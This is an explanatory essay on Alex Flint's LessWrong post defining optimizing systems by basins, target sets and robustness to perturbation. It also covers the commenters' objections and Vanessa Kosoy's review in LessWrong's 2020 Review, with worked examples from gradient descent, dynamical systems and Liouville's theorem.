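# Alex Flint's "The Ground of Optimization" and its reassessment in LessWrong's 2020 Review

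## The definition Flint proposed in June 2020

*The ground of optimization* is an essay that Alex Flint, who works on AI safety, posted in June 2020 on LessWrong, a forum for long-form writing about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Flint defines optimization as a way in which a whole physical system changes over time. His definition drops the usual division between something that optimizes and something that is optimized, such as an engineer and a factory or an algorithm and a number. Readers argued over the essay in the comments that summer, and LessWrong's users revisited it in the 2020 Review, a retrospective that ran from December 2021 to February 2022. Researchers who study how agents work internally have since adopted its vocabulary.

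The essay begins with two uses of the word "optimization". In computer science, an optimization algorithm looks for the answer that scores best on an objective function, a rule that gives each candidate answer a score. In engineering, people optimize a nail factory when they get more nails for what they put in. A program that solves an optimization problem and a team that builds a house seem to have something in common, and Flint wants to know what it is.

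Readers of LessWrong already had one answer. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, started from an agent's preference ordering, which ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best. Take the outcome that actually came about, count the outcomes that rank at least as high, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. Optimization power is then

−log₂ (outcomes at least as preferred as the actual one ÷ all possible outcomes)

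and its unit is the bit. If only 1 outcome in 1,024 is as good as the one achieved, the score is 10 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) has a smaller case: for the second best of eight outcomes the fraction is 2/8, which gives 2 bits. Where outcomes are not equally likely, a probability replaces the count, and the question becomes how likely so good a result would have been with no optimization going on. Each extra bit halves that probability.

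This formula requires an agent, its preferences and a background distribution over outcomes as inputs. It also does not account for how the outcome came about. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more bits, though both are equally easy to press.

Flint departs from Yudkowsky on two points. He does not assume that a system divides into a mind and its surroundings, and he identifies optimization by how the system responds to interference, whereas Yudkowsky looks at how improbable the final state is. The second point has a precedent in Yudkowsky's own work. *Measuring Optimization Power* remarks that it is useful to talk of optimization when people can disturb a system, lose the ability to predict its intermediate steps, and still predict a narrow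 final outcome. Flint makes a very similar idea his definition and treats it as a fact about the system, while Yudkowsky presents it as a point about what an observer knows.

### Configurations, basins and targets

A system's configuration space is the set of all states the whole system could be in. Flint picks out two regions within it, a basin of attraction and, inside the basin, a target configuration set that is small by comparison. An optimizing system is one that tends to evolve towards the target set from any starting point in the basin, and keeps doing so despite some range of perturbations, which are changes made to the configuration while the system is running.

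The target can contain more than one state, as long as the set of target states stays fixed. For example, a ball in a valley with several low points can come to rest at any of them, and a push may move it from one to another.

For the house, Flint imagines a sealed chamber containing the builders, their food and sleeping quarters, a power source, the materials, a blueprint, and whatever instructions and incentives the builders need. Under the ordinary laws of physics, the contents of the chamber tend towards an arrangement that includes a house. If someone enters at night and knocks down a wall, the builders rebuild it the next day. The basin consists of all the arrangements with viable humans and usable materials, and the target set consists of those in which the materials form the house on the blueprint. If the atoms were scrambled thoroughly enough, there would be no builders left and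 the contents would no longer tend towards a house.

The chamber is sealed so that the builders are part of the system. If the system were only the bricks, it would be an inert heap pushed into shape from outside, and one would need an optimizer to explain the pushing. With the builders included, there is no outside agent to explain, and one can ask whether the whole system heads for a small set of states. Flint insists on treating software as part of a whole physical system too. For a computer that runs an optimization algorithm, he takes the configurations to be physical arrangements of the machine's atoms. The target set is the arrangements in which certain memory cells hold the right answer, and the basin is the arrangements in which a working computer is running the code.

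### The square-root program

Flint's first worked example is a few lines of Python that compute the square root of two by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly takes a small step down the slope of an objective function. The objective is (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2 and positive everywhere else. Its slope, or gradient, is 4x(x² − 2). On each pass the program multiplies the gradient by a step size of 0.001 and subtracts the result from the current estimate:

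new x = x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2)

The first estimate is 1.0, where the gradient is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. The gradient there is about −3.984, so the third estimate is about 1.00798. Close to the root, each pass removes about 1.6 per cent of the remaining error. After roughly 1,300 passes the gradient is smaller than 10⁻⁸ and the loop stops, with an estimate within a billionth of √2.

Suppose someone opens a debugger halfway through and overwrites the estimate with 3. The program has no record of the earlier value and does not need one. At 3 the gradient is 84, so the next estimate is 2.916, the one after it is about 2.840, and the estimates keep falling back toward √2. The interference changes every later estimate and perhaps the number of passes, but not the answer. Flint points out how unusual this is. Overwriting a central variable in a web server while it is handling a request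 would likely cause a wrong answer or a crash.

Flint takes the basin here to be every floating-point number the variable can hold, and says the first guess can be any number. That claim is too strong. He does not work out where other starting values lead, but this is easy to calculate because each pass through the loop turns x into x(1.008 − 0.004x²).

| Start | Next values | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
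| 1 | 1.004, 1.00798, … | √2 |
| −1 | −1.004, −1.00798, … | −√2 |
| 0 | none: the gradient is zero and the loop stops | 0 |
| 20 | −11.84, −5.30, … | −√2 |
| 22 | −20.42, 13.46, … | √2 |
| 30 | −77.76, about 1,802, about −23 million, … | nowhere: the numbers grow until the program fails |

A start at −1 mirrors the run from 1 and finds the negative root, which satisfies the objective equally well. Zero is a balance point between the two roots. The large starts show the edge of a basin. Far from the root, the slope is so steep that a single step carries the estimate across zero. If the start is smaller than √502 (about 22.4) in absolute value, the estimate lands closer to zero than it began and eventually settles. It may change sign more than once on the way, which is why 20 and 22 finish at different roots. Beyond 22.4, every step lands farther from zero than the last. At exactly √502, the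 estimate would alternate forever between √502 and −√502.

Taken literally, Flint's claim fails for nearly all floating-point numbers. Almost half of the values in Python's standard format lie within about a billionth of zero, where the gradient is already small enough to stop the loop, and almost half lie more than 22.4 away from it. Fewer than one value in a hundred leads to √2.

The definition still holds. Every number between, say, 0.01 and 15 leads to √2, so the basin is far larger than its single target, and any overwriting that stays within that range is harmless. But the description of the basin needs correcting. The correction supports Flint's case for studying whole systems, because the basin's edge depends on how the program runs as well as on the objective function. Cutting the step size to 0.0001 without changing the objective moves the edge from 22.4 to about 70.7.

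Elsewhere in the essay, Flint himself says that every basin has a finite extent and that a system that crosses its basin's outer rim dies. He describes an existential catastrophe as the moment when life on Earth, considered as one optimizing system, crosses the rim of its basin.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

A ball in a valley fits the definition as well as the program does. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if it is pushed off course on the way. This is not much of a feat, so Flint needs a way to describe how the ball differs from a building crew. He proposes three measures but gives no formula for any of them.

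Robustness concerns how many kinds of perturbation a system can absorb, and how large they can be. The ball can still reach the bottom after changes to its position or velocity, but after little else. If it were turned into a cube, it would stay where it is. A second system adds a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. The target set is the same, but if someone builds a barrier across the slope, the robot can lift the ball over it. Flint says that the system with the robot optimizes more strongly because it can withstand more, and he sees a continuous range of cases between the two.

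The robot also makes the system vulnerable in new ways. Few microscopic changes would keep a bare ball from reaching the bottom of a valley, but flipping a single bit in the robot's memory might disable the robot. Flint uses "duality" for the extent to which a system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. In a highly dualistic system, the process continues despite large disturbances to the object, but small damage to the optimizing part can stop it. The older distinction between an optimizer and its object therefore still applies to some systems in Flint's scheme, and this difference in fragility is a rough test for which ones.

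His main example of a system that does not fit the picture is a tree. He takes a sealed cube of space, 100 metres on a side, containing fertile soil, air and one tree. Nearly all the possible arrangements of those atoms are a uniform haze of gas. A tiny fraction contain a living tree at some stage from a seed in the ground upwards, and these form the basin. The physics of moving sugar up and down a trunk limits the tree's size, and the target set consists of the arrangements in which the tree has reached its full size. If someone strips leaves, moves soil or saws off a branch, the tree will end up with a different shape but still grow towards full size. It can sprout a new trunk if it is cut at the base.

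Flint considers whether natural selection or DNA could be the part of the tree that does the optimizing, and rejects both. Natural selection may explain why the tree exists, but it is not a region inside the cube in the way that the robot is a region of the valley. DNA is a more promising candidate because it stays the same throughout the tree's life and small changes to it can do great harm. But every cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies hardly matters, and DNA achieves nothing without the cell's machinery to read it and the rest of the tree to collect water and energy. Flint also answers the objection that a tree has no intentions. He argues that people who demand a central mind with central intentions are projecting their picture of themselves, and that human minds are less centralized than people think. He then leaves the question of intention aside.

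The third measure, retargetability, is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target set while leaving it an optimizing system. The robot scores high because reversing one sign in its code would make it carry the ball to the highest point in the valley just as persistently. The bare ball scores low because no tiny change will make it roll somewhere else. Flint puts the tree in between, since growing a tree with differently shaped leaves would require altering the genes in all its cells at once. That is true of a grown tree, but a seed belongs to the same basin and has far fewer cells, so the same alteration would be much smaller. Retargetability can evidently depend on when one intervenes.

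Flint comes closest to saying what an agent is when he discusses retargetability. If people can find the small changes that swap one target for another, and some of those targets match what they want, they can steer the system between basins. He suggests that this may point to a concept with some similarity to agency, but he doesn't develop the idea.

### Billiard balls and satellites

Flint's definition is broad, but it excludes some systems that settle down, such as a billiard table with the balls in motion. Left alone, the balls come to rest. But if someone moves one ball a few inches while the others are still rolling, they all come to rest in a different arrangement, because they don't tend toward any small set of arrangements. Flint finds no kind of push that the billiard table withstands, whereas the ball in the valley withstands at least some. The definition excludes a capped bottle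 of water, which Daniel Filan had raised as a problem for earlier definitions, for a similar reason: a molecule outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

His other negative example is a satellite orbiting the Earth. A small disturbance shifts the satellite into a slightly different orbit, where it stays, so the effect does not grow as it does on the billiard table. Because nothing brings the satellite back to its old orbit, Flint says this is not an optimizing system either.

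Later in the essay, Flint contradicts himself when he compares his terms with those of dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of states that change over time. In that theory, a target set is called an "attractor". The simplest kind is a fixed point, which the square-root program has. Another kind is the limit cycle, a stable loop of states that a system settles into and repeats, and Flint's example is a satellite in orbit. If that were right, the satellite would return to its orbit after a small nudge, and it would be an optimizing system after all.

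The earlier ruling is correct, at least for an idealized satellite with no air to slow it down. An attracting limit cycle pulls in nearby paths, but a satellite's orbit has other orbits right beside it, and nothing moves the satellite from one to another. A pendulum clock would have been a better example. Its escapement, the mechanism that feeds energy to the pendulum, restores the usual swing after a small push. By Flint's definition, the clock is therefore an optimizing system whose target set is the whole loop of states in a regular swing, which shows that a system can reach its target and keep moving.

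### Drexler's services and embedded agents

Flint compares his idea with two other attempts to get away from the picture of a mind acting on a world. One is Comprehensive AI Services, which Eric Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler observed that studies of superintelligence had typically cast AI as a rational agent pursuing its goals. He instead treated advanced AI as a collection of services, in which agents are one kind of product among many. Flint describes optimizing systems as a class smaller than all AI services and larger than goal-directed agents, and he thinks they deserve special attention because they could reshape the world. A neural network that picks out faces in images is an AI system but not an optimizing system. A robot whose goal is to move a ball somewhere is a goal-directed agent. Flint's example of the class between them is a tree, and Vanessa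 Kosoy objected in the 2020 Review that a tree is not an AI system.

The other is *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, which Flint names as a strong inspiration. Demski and Garrabrant call an agent dualistic if it stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed channels. Their standard example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally rational agent. Real agents are smaller than the world they act in and are made of the same sort of parts. Flint identifies two problems that come from ignoring this. First, a dualistic agent's thinking affects the world only through its explicit actions, so it is hard to design one that examines and improves its own thinking. Second, an agent that obeys the same physical laws as everything else may notice this and then get confused when it tries to work out what would follow from actions it won't take.

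Flint reads *Embedded Agency* as a list of the pitfalls of starting from the concept of an optimizer, and hopes that starting from optimizing systems will avoid them. He does not show that it does, since the essay doesn't explain self-improvement or counterfactual reasoning in terms of optimizing systems. He concludes more modestly that the word "optimizer" remains useful to people who design intelligent systems, but that they should be wary of treating it as a basic category, because the question of whether a particular thing is an optimizer may have no answer.

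## Objections and replies in the summer of 2020

Readers mostly admired the essay. Adam Gleave, an AI researcher, called the definition one of his favourite formalizations of optimization so far, but then described how to make any system look like an arbitrarily powerful optimizer. Other commenters doubted that a goal needs a target set, that optimization has to take time, or that physics allows a large set of states to shrink into a small one.

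### Bottle caps and livers

Daniel Filan had offered the bottle cap as a counterexample to definitions like Yudkowsky's. Water molecules have far fewer possible positions inside a bottle than inside and outside it together, so a definition based on improbability would count a cap that keeps them in as an optimizer. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint takes both the basin and the target set to be all the arrangements with the water inside the bottle. Nothing moves from a larger set to a smaller one, so the capped bottle does not qualify, just as a rock on a beach does not qualify by staying in one piece. Flint regards this as the same point as the fact that the water does not return once it is outside.

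A reader at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, whose comments a colleague posted, objected that Flint had simply chosen to make the two sets equal. She imagined the bottle in a sealed room, with a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. Eventually every water molecule in the room would hit the cap and end up in the bottle. If the basin contains only arrangements with the water already inside, this is not an optimizing system. If the basin also contains arrangements with water outside, this is an optimizing system, even though the water behaves identically in both cases.

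The natural repair is to count a system as optimizing if some choice of basin and target set fits its behaviour. The one-way cap then qualifies, but an ordinary cap does not, because no choice of sets makes it pull water in. Flint seems to read the definition this way. He told another commenter that a container built to evaporate water poured anywhere into it and condense it in the middle would be an optimizing system, though one with nothing like agency.

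But this reading counts a great many things as optimizing systems. The reader from Johns Hopkins noted that atmospheric drag brings a satellite down, so a satellite is an optimizing system if the target is burnt wreckage on the ground. The billiard table also qualifies if a configuration includes velocities, as it must when Flint lets someone change the speed of the ball in the valley. "Every ball at rest" is then a small target set, and the table reaches it however often someone moves a ball. Another commenter pointed out that a metal bar evens out its temperature from almost any starting distribution, and that even a bottle cap returns to its shape after a slight deformation. Flint's definition makes the cap an optimizing system for its own shape, though not for keeping water in a bottle.

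*Defining optimization*, a wiki article from the research group Dovetail, accepts this sort of result. It argues that most attempts at a definition will include anything that falls into an attractor, while people care about optimization because it is unusual or impressive. It therefore calls for a good measure of the degree of optimization. *Selection vs Control*, an earlier LessWrong post, speculated about a measure of "control power" that would score bottle caps very low and thermostats high, but did not supply one.

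Filan's other example was the human liver. Someone working to make money would stop earning if their liver failed, so a careless definition might count the liver as an optimizer of their income. Flint looks instead at the person together with the whole economy. That system is an optimizing system because it tends towards states with a high bank balance and can overcome many obstacles. Flint compares asking whether the liver is the part doing the optimizing to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

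Filan replied that Flint had misread the question. A liver clearly is an optimizer, since it does various jobs reliably and helps to keep the body in a steady state. But Filan had asked whether it optimizes the person's income, and it does not. Flint's terms can express this better than his answer did. If the system is the liver and the blood it regulates, the target set is a range of healthy blood chemistry, which does not involve income. It is a mistake to conclude that a part optimizes whatever stops happening when someone removes it.

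Filan later offered the opposite kind of counterexample to the same removal test in a comment under *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose a decent Go player is trying to win a game and does not know that the champion Shin Jinseo is standing behind them, ready to take over if they play badly or die. Removing the player would make their side more likely to win, yet the player is obviously not trying to lose. Filan thought Flint's definition gets this case right, at least against a weaker opponent. It does if the system consists of the player, the opponent and the board. If the system also includes Shin, the definition shows only that the whole group heads very robustly for a win, not who is responsible.

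Flint's notion of duality was supposed to help with such questions, since an engine of optimization should be more fragile than the thing it works on. John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, liked the idea at first but then found a counterexample. A well-built AI would be the engine, yet it should survive the loss of a server, corrupted data and perhaps even small bugs in its own code. Flint agreed that duality is not a good test for whether a system contains something like an AI.

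### Gleave's dummy dimensions

Gleave objected that adding irrelevant variables to the configuration space can make a system appear to optimize more. A system with 1,024 possible states that always ends in the same one scores log₂(1,024 ÷ 1) = 10 bits if one measures optimization by how much smaller the target set is than the basin. Adding 20 binary variables that the dynamics reset to zero at every step raises the number of states to 1,024 × 2²⁰, or about 1.07 billion, but the target set is still a single state. The score rises to 30 bits, although the system does nothing new of interest. Flint's idea of robustness has the same weakness, because each dummy variable is one more thing that someone can disturb without changing where the system ends up.

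Flint's insistence on physical configurations partly answers the objection, because it rules out variables that exist only in someone's description of the system. But it does not rule out Gleave's more realistic example, a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero. The program scores 8 bits with an 8-bit variable and 64 bits with a 64-bit variable, although the task is no harder.

Gleave suggested choosing the configuration space by Occam's razor, but expected the result to depend on the observer's prior assumptions. Ideally, two observers' scores would differ by at most a constant. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, has a guarantee of this kind because changing the programming language alters it by a bounded amount. Gleave suspected that no such guarantee might be possible for optimization.

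Scores are still comparable within one configuration space. If a second system shrinks the same 1,024 states to 4, it scores 8 bits, or 28 with the dummy variables, which is 2 bits less than the first system in both cases. One can therefore compare a valley with a working robot to the same valley with the robot switched off. A score for a tree or a program means little on its own, and so does the difference between the two scores.

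### Goals without a destination

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Flint never defines what it means for a system to evolve "towards" a target set. Either the system must reach the set, or the definition needs a measure of how close it is getting. But such a measure already ranks all the configurations, so it is unclear why they should also be divided into targets and non-targets. Ngo proposed keeping the perturbations but replacing the target set with a utility function, which assigns a number to every configuration. An optimizing system would then be one that keeps increasing this number despite perturbations.

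Ngo's example was a person who wants to travel as fast as possible. Whatever speed they reach, they try to go faster, so no set of states is their target. The same problem arises in Flint's own discussion of the liver, where he notes that a bank balance has no upper bound. Flint conceded to Ngo that target sets cannot describe a system that keeps moving in one direction with no end state.

Flint was wary of utility functions because one can always find some preference ordering that ranks whatever a system did at the top, which would make every system an optimizing system. Requiring the ordering to be compact might prevent this, but he called that "quite dicey". He wanted the definition to pick out systems that return to their course after being disturbed.

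The commenter ESRogs replied that target sets have the same problem, because a target set could include every state the system might end up in, and the system would then always reach it. Flint prevents this by requiring the set to be small, and a supporter of utility functions can require the function to be simple. Both sides must then explain how to measure the property they rely on. ESRogs is right about this, and Gleave's example shows how hard it is to measure "small".

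Ngo also argued that the danger was less general than Flint feared. Ngo's example was a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If someone moves the rock out of the box and nothing else happens, only a constant utility function seems to fit, and one can exclude constant functions just as one excludes a target set that contains every configuration. Flint accepted this and began to think that a version of the definition with preference orderings was possible. It would need a measure of how tightly the ordering constrains the system, and that measure would have to assign almost no value to a utility function that rises with entropy. Otherwise the second law of thermodynamics would make every closed system count as an optimizer. Flint asked whether Ngo knew of a suitable measure. Ngo preferred to define optimization by the computation a system carries out, such as planning towards a goal,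 rather than by outcomes.

Flint could have partly answered the travelling example with a series of target sets: all states above 100 kilometres per hour, all states above 200, and so on. The traveller enters each set in turn and returns to it after someone slows them down. This captures the trend towards higher speeds, as long as the states above each threshold are few compared with the basin. Whether they are few again depends on how one counts them.

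Joe Collman, another commenter, described a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a particular position for as long as possible, and which loses interest once someone disturbs it. The target set and the basin are identical, as they are for the bottle cap, so the definition excludes this AI. Including the room in the system would let the AI qualify. If a cat walks towards the board and the AI shuts the door, the system has moved from a threatened position to a safe one, and the safe positions can serve as a smaller target set. But one would think to draw the sets that way only after working out the AI's goal. A utility function that is high while the position lasts expresses the goal more directly, although Ngo's version would also need a change, because this AI only keeps utility from falling and never raises it.

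Ngo's other case, which he credited to Ramana Kumar, was a large black hole placed in the middle of a galaxy. He asked whether the galaxy would then be a system that optimizes for a really big black hole. Flint said yes, and added that a large planet near several small ones would also qualify if it eventually absorbed them. He compared both to a ball rolling downhill, since a black hole does not respond meaningfully to hurdles in its path. He conceded that his definition was therefore not yet a good definition of agency.

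That concession is sound, but the "yes" was hasty. Most stars in such a galaxy would keep orbiting rather than fall into the black hole. The galaxy qualifies only if something, such as a gradual loss of orbital energy, eventually makes them fall in.

### Solvers that finish in one pass

Wentworth's main objection was that the definition requires time, since a system has to start outside the target set and end inside it. But an optimization problem has no before and after. The task is only to find the candidate that scores best, and a program can sometimes do this without improving on any earlier guess. To minimize x² − 6x + 10, for example, a program can work out the slope, 2x − 6, set it to zero and solve for x = 3. Wentworth thought such a program was clearly an optimizer.

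Flint replied that people rarely use such methods in practice. Gaussian elimination, for example, solves linear equations by subtracting multiples of one equation from the others until only one unknown remains, then working backwards. But he said it is so unstable that people most likely use the singular value decomposition instead, which computers calculate by repeated approximation.

This is wrong as a description of practice. Gaussian elimination is the standard way to solve an ordinary square system of equations, and common software such as NumPy and MATLAB relies on it. Rounding errors are a real concern, and Urschel's *Numerical Stability in Gaussian Elimination* describes how urgent the subject became once computers arrived in the 1940s. The usual remedy is to reorder the equations, which does not require iteration. For example, in the system 10⁻²⁰x + y = 1 and x + y = 2, both unknowns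 are very close to 1. A computer that uses the first equation to eliminate x from the second gets x = 0 because of rounding, but it gets x = 1 if it swaps the equations first.

Flint's argument is stronger for errors that come from outside. A program can solve x + y = 3 and x − y = 1 by subtracting the first equation from the second, which gives −2y = −2, so y = 1 and x = 2. If someone changes the right-hand side to −4 just before the last step, the program will report y = 2 and x = 1 without detecting that x − y is now −1. An iterative solver that checks its current guess against the original equations on every pass would recover. This difference matters by Flint's standard, so he can consistently say that only the iterative method is an optimizing system.

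Wentworth answered that where iteration occurs, it often solves only part of the problem. The quadratic formula gives its answer in one step, but a computer may need iteration to find the square root inside it. Wentworth suspected that much reasoning works like this, with loops that solve small problems inside a larger procedure that does not loop. If an AI reasoned this way, giving each loop the right goal might not give the whole system the right goal.

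A later commenter tried to defend the definition by treating the whole computer as the system. The computer's memory does pass through a sequence of states, and the solver replaces whatever number the output cell held at the start with the right answer. But a program that always writes 7 into the cell would pass the same test.

Flint set out to compare programs like Wentworth's one-pass solver with a team building a house, but his answer excludes such solvers because it covers only algorithms that correct themselves as they run.

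### Mushrooms and the second law

The objection from entropy is the most damaging to the definition as Flint wrote it. Entropy measures, roughly, how many microscopic arrangements fit what one can see of a system, and it tends to increase in a closed system. One commenter imagined a sealed container of dirt, air and fungal spores. If a growing tree is an optimizing system, a growing mushroom should be one too. But growth releases heat, and the atoms can form a grown mushroom in vastly more ways than they can form dirt with the nutrients still in it, so the supposed target set is larger than the set of starting states.

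Flint had discussed entropy in *The ground of optimization*, but in connection with a different problem. A sealed chamber will eventually exhaust its power source, and everything in it will decay into a uniform gas, so strictly speaking nothing in it tends towards a house or a tree forever. This did not trouble Flint much, since people describe thermostats without mentioning the heat death of the universe. He suggested either assuming that power comes from outside or requiring the system to approach its target only up to some time T.

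A time limit deals with the eventual decay, but it does not help with the mushroom. In classical physics, the exact state of a closed system consists of a position q and a momentum p for every particle in each direction. They change according to Hamilton's equations, in which H is the total energy:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

To see whether a small region of states expands or contracts, one differentiates the first rate by q and the second by p, and adds the results. Each pair contributes ∂²H/∂q∂p − ∂²H/∂p∂q, which is zero. The region can therefore stretch and fold, but its volume stays the same, a result known as Liouville's theorem.

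It sets a strict limit on Flint's definition. If a fraction f of the basin lies in the target set at time T, then

volume of target set ≥ f × volume of basin

A target set a thousand times smaller than its basin can hold at most a thousandth of the basin's states at any one moment. This limit holds however long the system runs, so no choice of T avoids it. It also rules out the one-way bottle cap, at least in a sealed room with no power source and nowhere to put waste heat.

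The ball in the valley follows the rule even though it comes to rest at the bottom from many starting points. Friction turns its energy into heat, and the differences between the starting points survive as tiny differences in how the atoms of the ball and the ground are moving. In an exact description, there are far more states with the ball at the bottom than states of the same total energy with the ball still on the slope.

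Flint's external power source is closer to a solution because it opens the system, but power alone is not enough. Liouville's theorem still holds when an outside force pushes the particles about on a fixed schedule, and a tree that absorbed sunlight without losing heat would overheat. The system also needs somewhere to send its waste heat. Then its own states can converge while those of the surroundings spread out to compensate. For a ball in a bowl-shaped valley, with friction that slows it at a rate of γ times its speed, a region of positions and velocities shrinks by a factor of e^(−γt) over time t. If γ is 0.1 per second, the region is about 400 times smaller after a minute. But with a heat outlet, Flint can no longer say, as he does at the start of the essay, that an optimizing system is physically closed.

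The alternative is to keep the system closed but describe it more coarsely, by the position of the ball or the shape of the mushroom rather than the motion of each atom. Many exact states then share one description, and a large set of descriptions can shrink to a small one without breaking any physical law. Flint does this informally when he says that the ball ends up "at the bottom". But whether a system counts as an optimizer then depends on how it is described, as his discussion of the universe shows. The universe tends towards maximum entropy, but Flint says it is not an optimizing system, or at most an extremely weak one, because nearly all its possible configurations are already close to maximum entropy. The reader from Johns Hopkins concluded the opposite, that a system is a strong optimizer if it gets nearly everything into its target set.

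The relative size of a target set depends on how states are counted. If 100 gas molecules all start in the left half of a box, they soon spread out, and after that there are usually between 40 and 60 on the left. If one records which half each molecule is in, about 96 per cent of all arrangements fall in that range, so the target set is hardly smaller than the whole space. If one records only the number on the left, 21 of the 101 possibilities fall in the range, so the target set is about a fifth of the space. Flint uses the first kind of count to exclude the universe, and the same kind of count would exclude the mushroom.

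## The assessment in the 2020 Review

The 2020 Review was LessWrong's third, and it had three phases. Users voted to nominate posts, had until 11 January 2022 to review them, and then voted again on every post with at least one review. The announcement of the discussion phase, *2020 Review*, asked reviewers to check whether a post's claims had held up and invited authors to review their own work.

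Users nominated 400 posts, according to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, and 121 of them received a review and went on to the final vote. In that vote, which was open to anyone who had registered before 2020, 211 users cast 2,877 votes, or about 24 per post. The instructions for the final vote, also titled *2020 Review*, gave each voter 500 points. A score of 1 meant that a post was good, 4 that it was quite important and 9 that it was extremely important, and voters could also give negative scores. A score of n used (n² + n)/2 points, so a 4 used 10 and a 9 used 45. Eleven 9s used almost all 500 points, and the system scaled down the votes of anyone who went over.

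*The ground of optimization* finished 10th or 11th, depending on whether one counted all voters or only those with at least 1,000 karma, the points that users earn when others upvote their writing. *Simulacra Levels and their Interactions* took the other place in each count. The organizers usually gave prizes to about the top ten, so Flint's essay was at the cutoff. They had asked users to vote for posts that made a significant intellectual contribution, so the result is good evidence that readers valued the essay, but not that they thought Flint had answered the objections from 2020.

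Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, wrote the only review of the essay. Her review won $200, and the other five prizewinning reviews in that round won $100 each. *2020 Review Article*, a January 2022 survey of the reviewed posts, mentions the essay in one sentence, among the year's attempts to define concepts for AI alignment.

Kosoy called the definition a useful perspective and encouraged people to study AI with the tools of dynamical systems theory. But she thought the definition was not especially new, so its value had to come from its applications. She considered two applications, to embedded agency and to Drexler's AI services, and argued that both fail because the definition leaves out learning.

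### The perturbation clause

Kosoy says the part of Flint's definition about perturbations is redundant. If a perturbation leaves the system inside the basin, the system will still move toward the target, as it does from any point in the basin. Flint makes nearly the same argument when he treats his two reasons for excluding the bottle cap as one.

Kosoy's argument works for a single disturbance if the system's future depends only on its present configuration. In the square-root program, for example, overwriting the estimate with 3 produces the same run as starting with a guess of 3.

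Repeated disturbances can keep a system away from its target even if it would recover from each one alone. Suppose someone adds 0.01 to the estimate after every pass. The estimate never leaves the range from which the program finds √2, but it climbs until the program's own correction is also 0.01 per pass, which happens at about 1.83, and it stays around there for as long as the additions continue. If the additions are 0.0001, it stays at about 1.420, much closer to the root at 1.414. The size of the basin is not enough to predict this, because the result also depends on how quickly the system recovers and how often the disturbances come.

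A clause about continual perturbations would therefore add something to the definition, but Flint's wording doesn't settle whether he intends one. He requires only that the tendency continue, and the program still pulls the estimate back towards √2 on every pass, even though it never reaches it. The reader from Johns Hopkins had noticed in 2020 that this wording allows an optimizing system that never reaches its target. Her example was a billiard table with pockets. Without friction, she reasoned, all the balls would eventually fall in, unless they got stuck in a repeating pattern. If friction counts as a perturbation, an ordinary table tends towards having every ball in a pocket, but the balls usually stop before that happens.

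A disturbance can also change the rule by which a system moves. Near √2, each pass of the program multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 16s, where s is the step size. With Flint's step size of 0.001, the factor is 0.984. Raising the step size to 0.01 lowers the factor to 0.84, so the program converges faster. Raising it to 0.2 makes the factor −2.2, so each step overshoots the root and lands more than twice as far away on the other side. If the configuration is just the estimate, Kosoy's argument fails, because this last change destroys the tendency to converge without moving the estimate.

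But the step size is also in the computer's memory, and Flint insists on treating the whole machine as the system. An estimate of 1.4 with a step size of 0.01 is therefore a different configuration from the same estimate with a step size of 0.2, and only the first is inside the basin. Under this description, changing the step size from 0.01 to 0.2 moves the system out of its basin, so the perturbation clause is redundant again.

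Flint does not always follow his own rule. When he adds a robot to the valley, he still describes the basin as all the places where the ball could start. The systems with and without the robot then have the same basin and the same target set, so only the perturbation clause can express that the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. If Flint had counted valleys with barriers among the configurations, the system with the robot would have had a larger basin. Kosoy's objection therefore holds for isolated disturbances to a fully described system, but Flint needed the clause here because he had left the barriers out of his description.

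### Attractors in dynamical systems theory

Without the perturbation clause, Kosoy argues, Flint has defined an attractor. Flint largely agrees, since he equates target sets with attractors himself.

The two ideas differ slightly. Kosoy quotes Wikipedia's definition of an attractor as a set of states that a system tends towards from a wide variety of starting conditions, and stays close to if it is slightly disturbed. Flint's concept is broader in one respect, because it includes some systems that fail the second condition. For example, a clock hand might turn only clockwise, slow down as it approaches twelve and stop there. It ends at twelve wherever it starts, so by Flint's definition the target is that single position and the basin is the whole dial. But if someone nudges the hand slightly past twelve, it goes all the way round before it stops again, so it doesn't stay close to twelve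 as the quoted definition requires. Flint's concept is also narrower in another respect, because he requires the target set to be small compared with the basin.

Flint said he had not yet found out whether the theory covers attractors that operate along only some of a system's dimensions. This puzzled Kosoy, who replied that such an attractor is just a submanifold, a smooth curve or surface inside the larger space, and completely standard. A simple case has two variables:

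dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = 0

Here x shrinks towards zero while y never changes. A system that starts at (3, 5) approaches (0, 5), and one that starts at (−2, 1) approaches (0, 1). The system approaches the line x = 0 from every starting point, so the whole line attracts, but which point on the line it approaches depends on where it started. Similarly, a ball in a long, level gutter settles at the bottom but can come to rest anywhere along its length. Kosoy is right that the theory already handles such cases.

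Flint also suggested a connection between robustness and well-posedness. A mathematical model is well posed if its equations have exactly one solution and that solution changes continuously with the starting conditions. Flint noted that robustness requires more than continuity, because the system must also return to the same target. The satellite's motion, for example, is continuous but not robust. Continuity also does not guarantee that two nearby starts will end close together. In the square-root program, starts of 0.01 and −0.01 stay close for many passes but end at opposite roots.

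Much of Flint's definition is standard, which does not count against it because he borrowed openly. But the concept of an attractor alone does not distinguish a ball from a robot. Flint proposed duality and retargetability partly to make that distinction, and Kosoy's review discusses neither.

### Agency and learning

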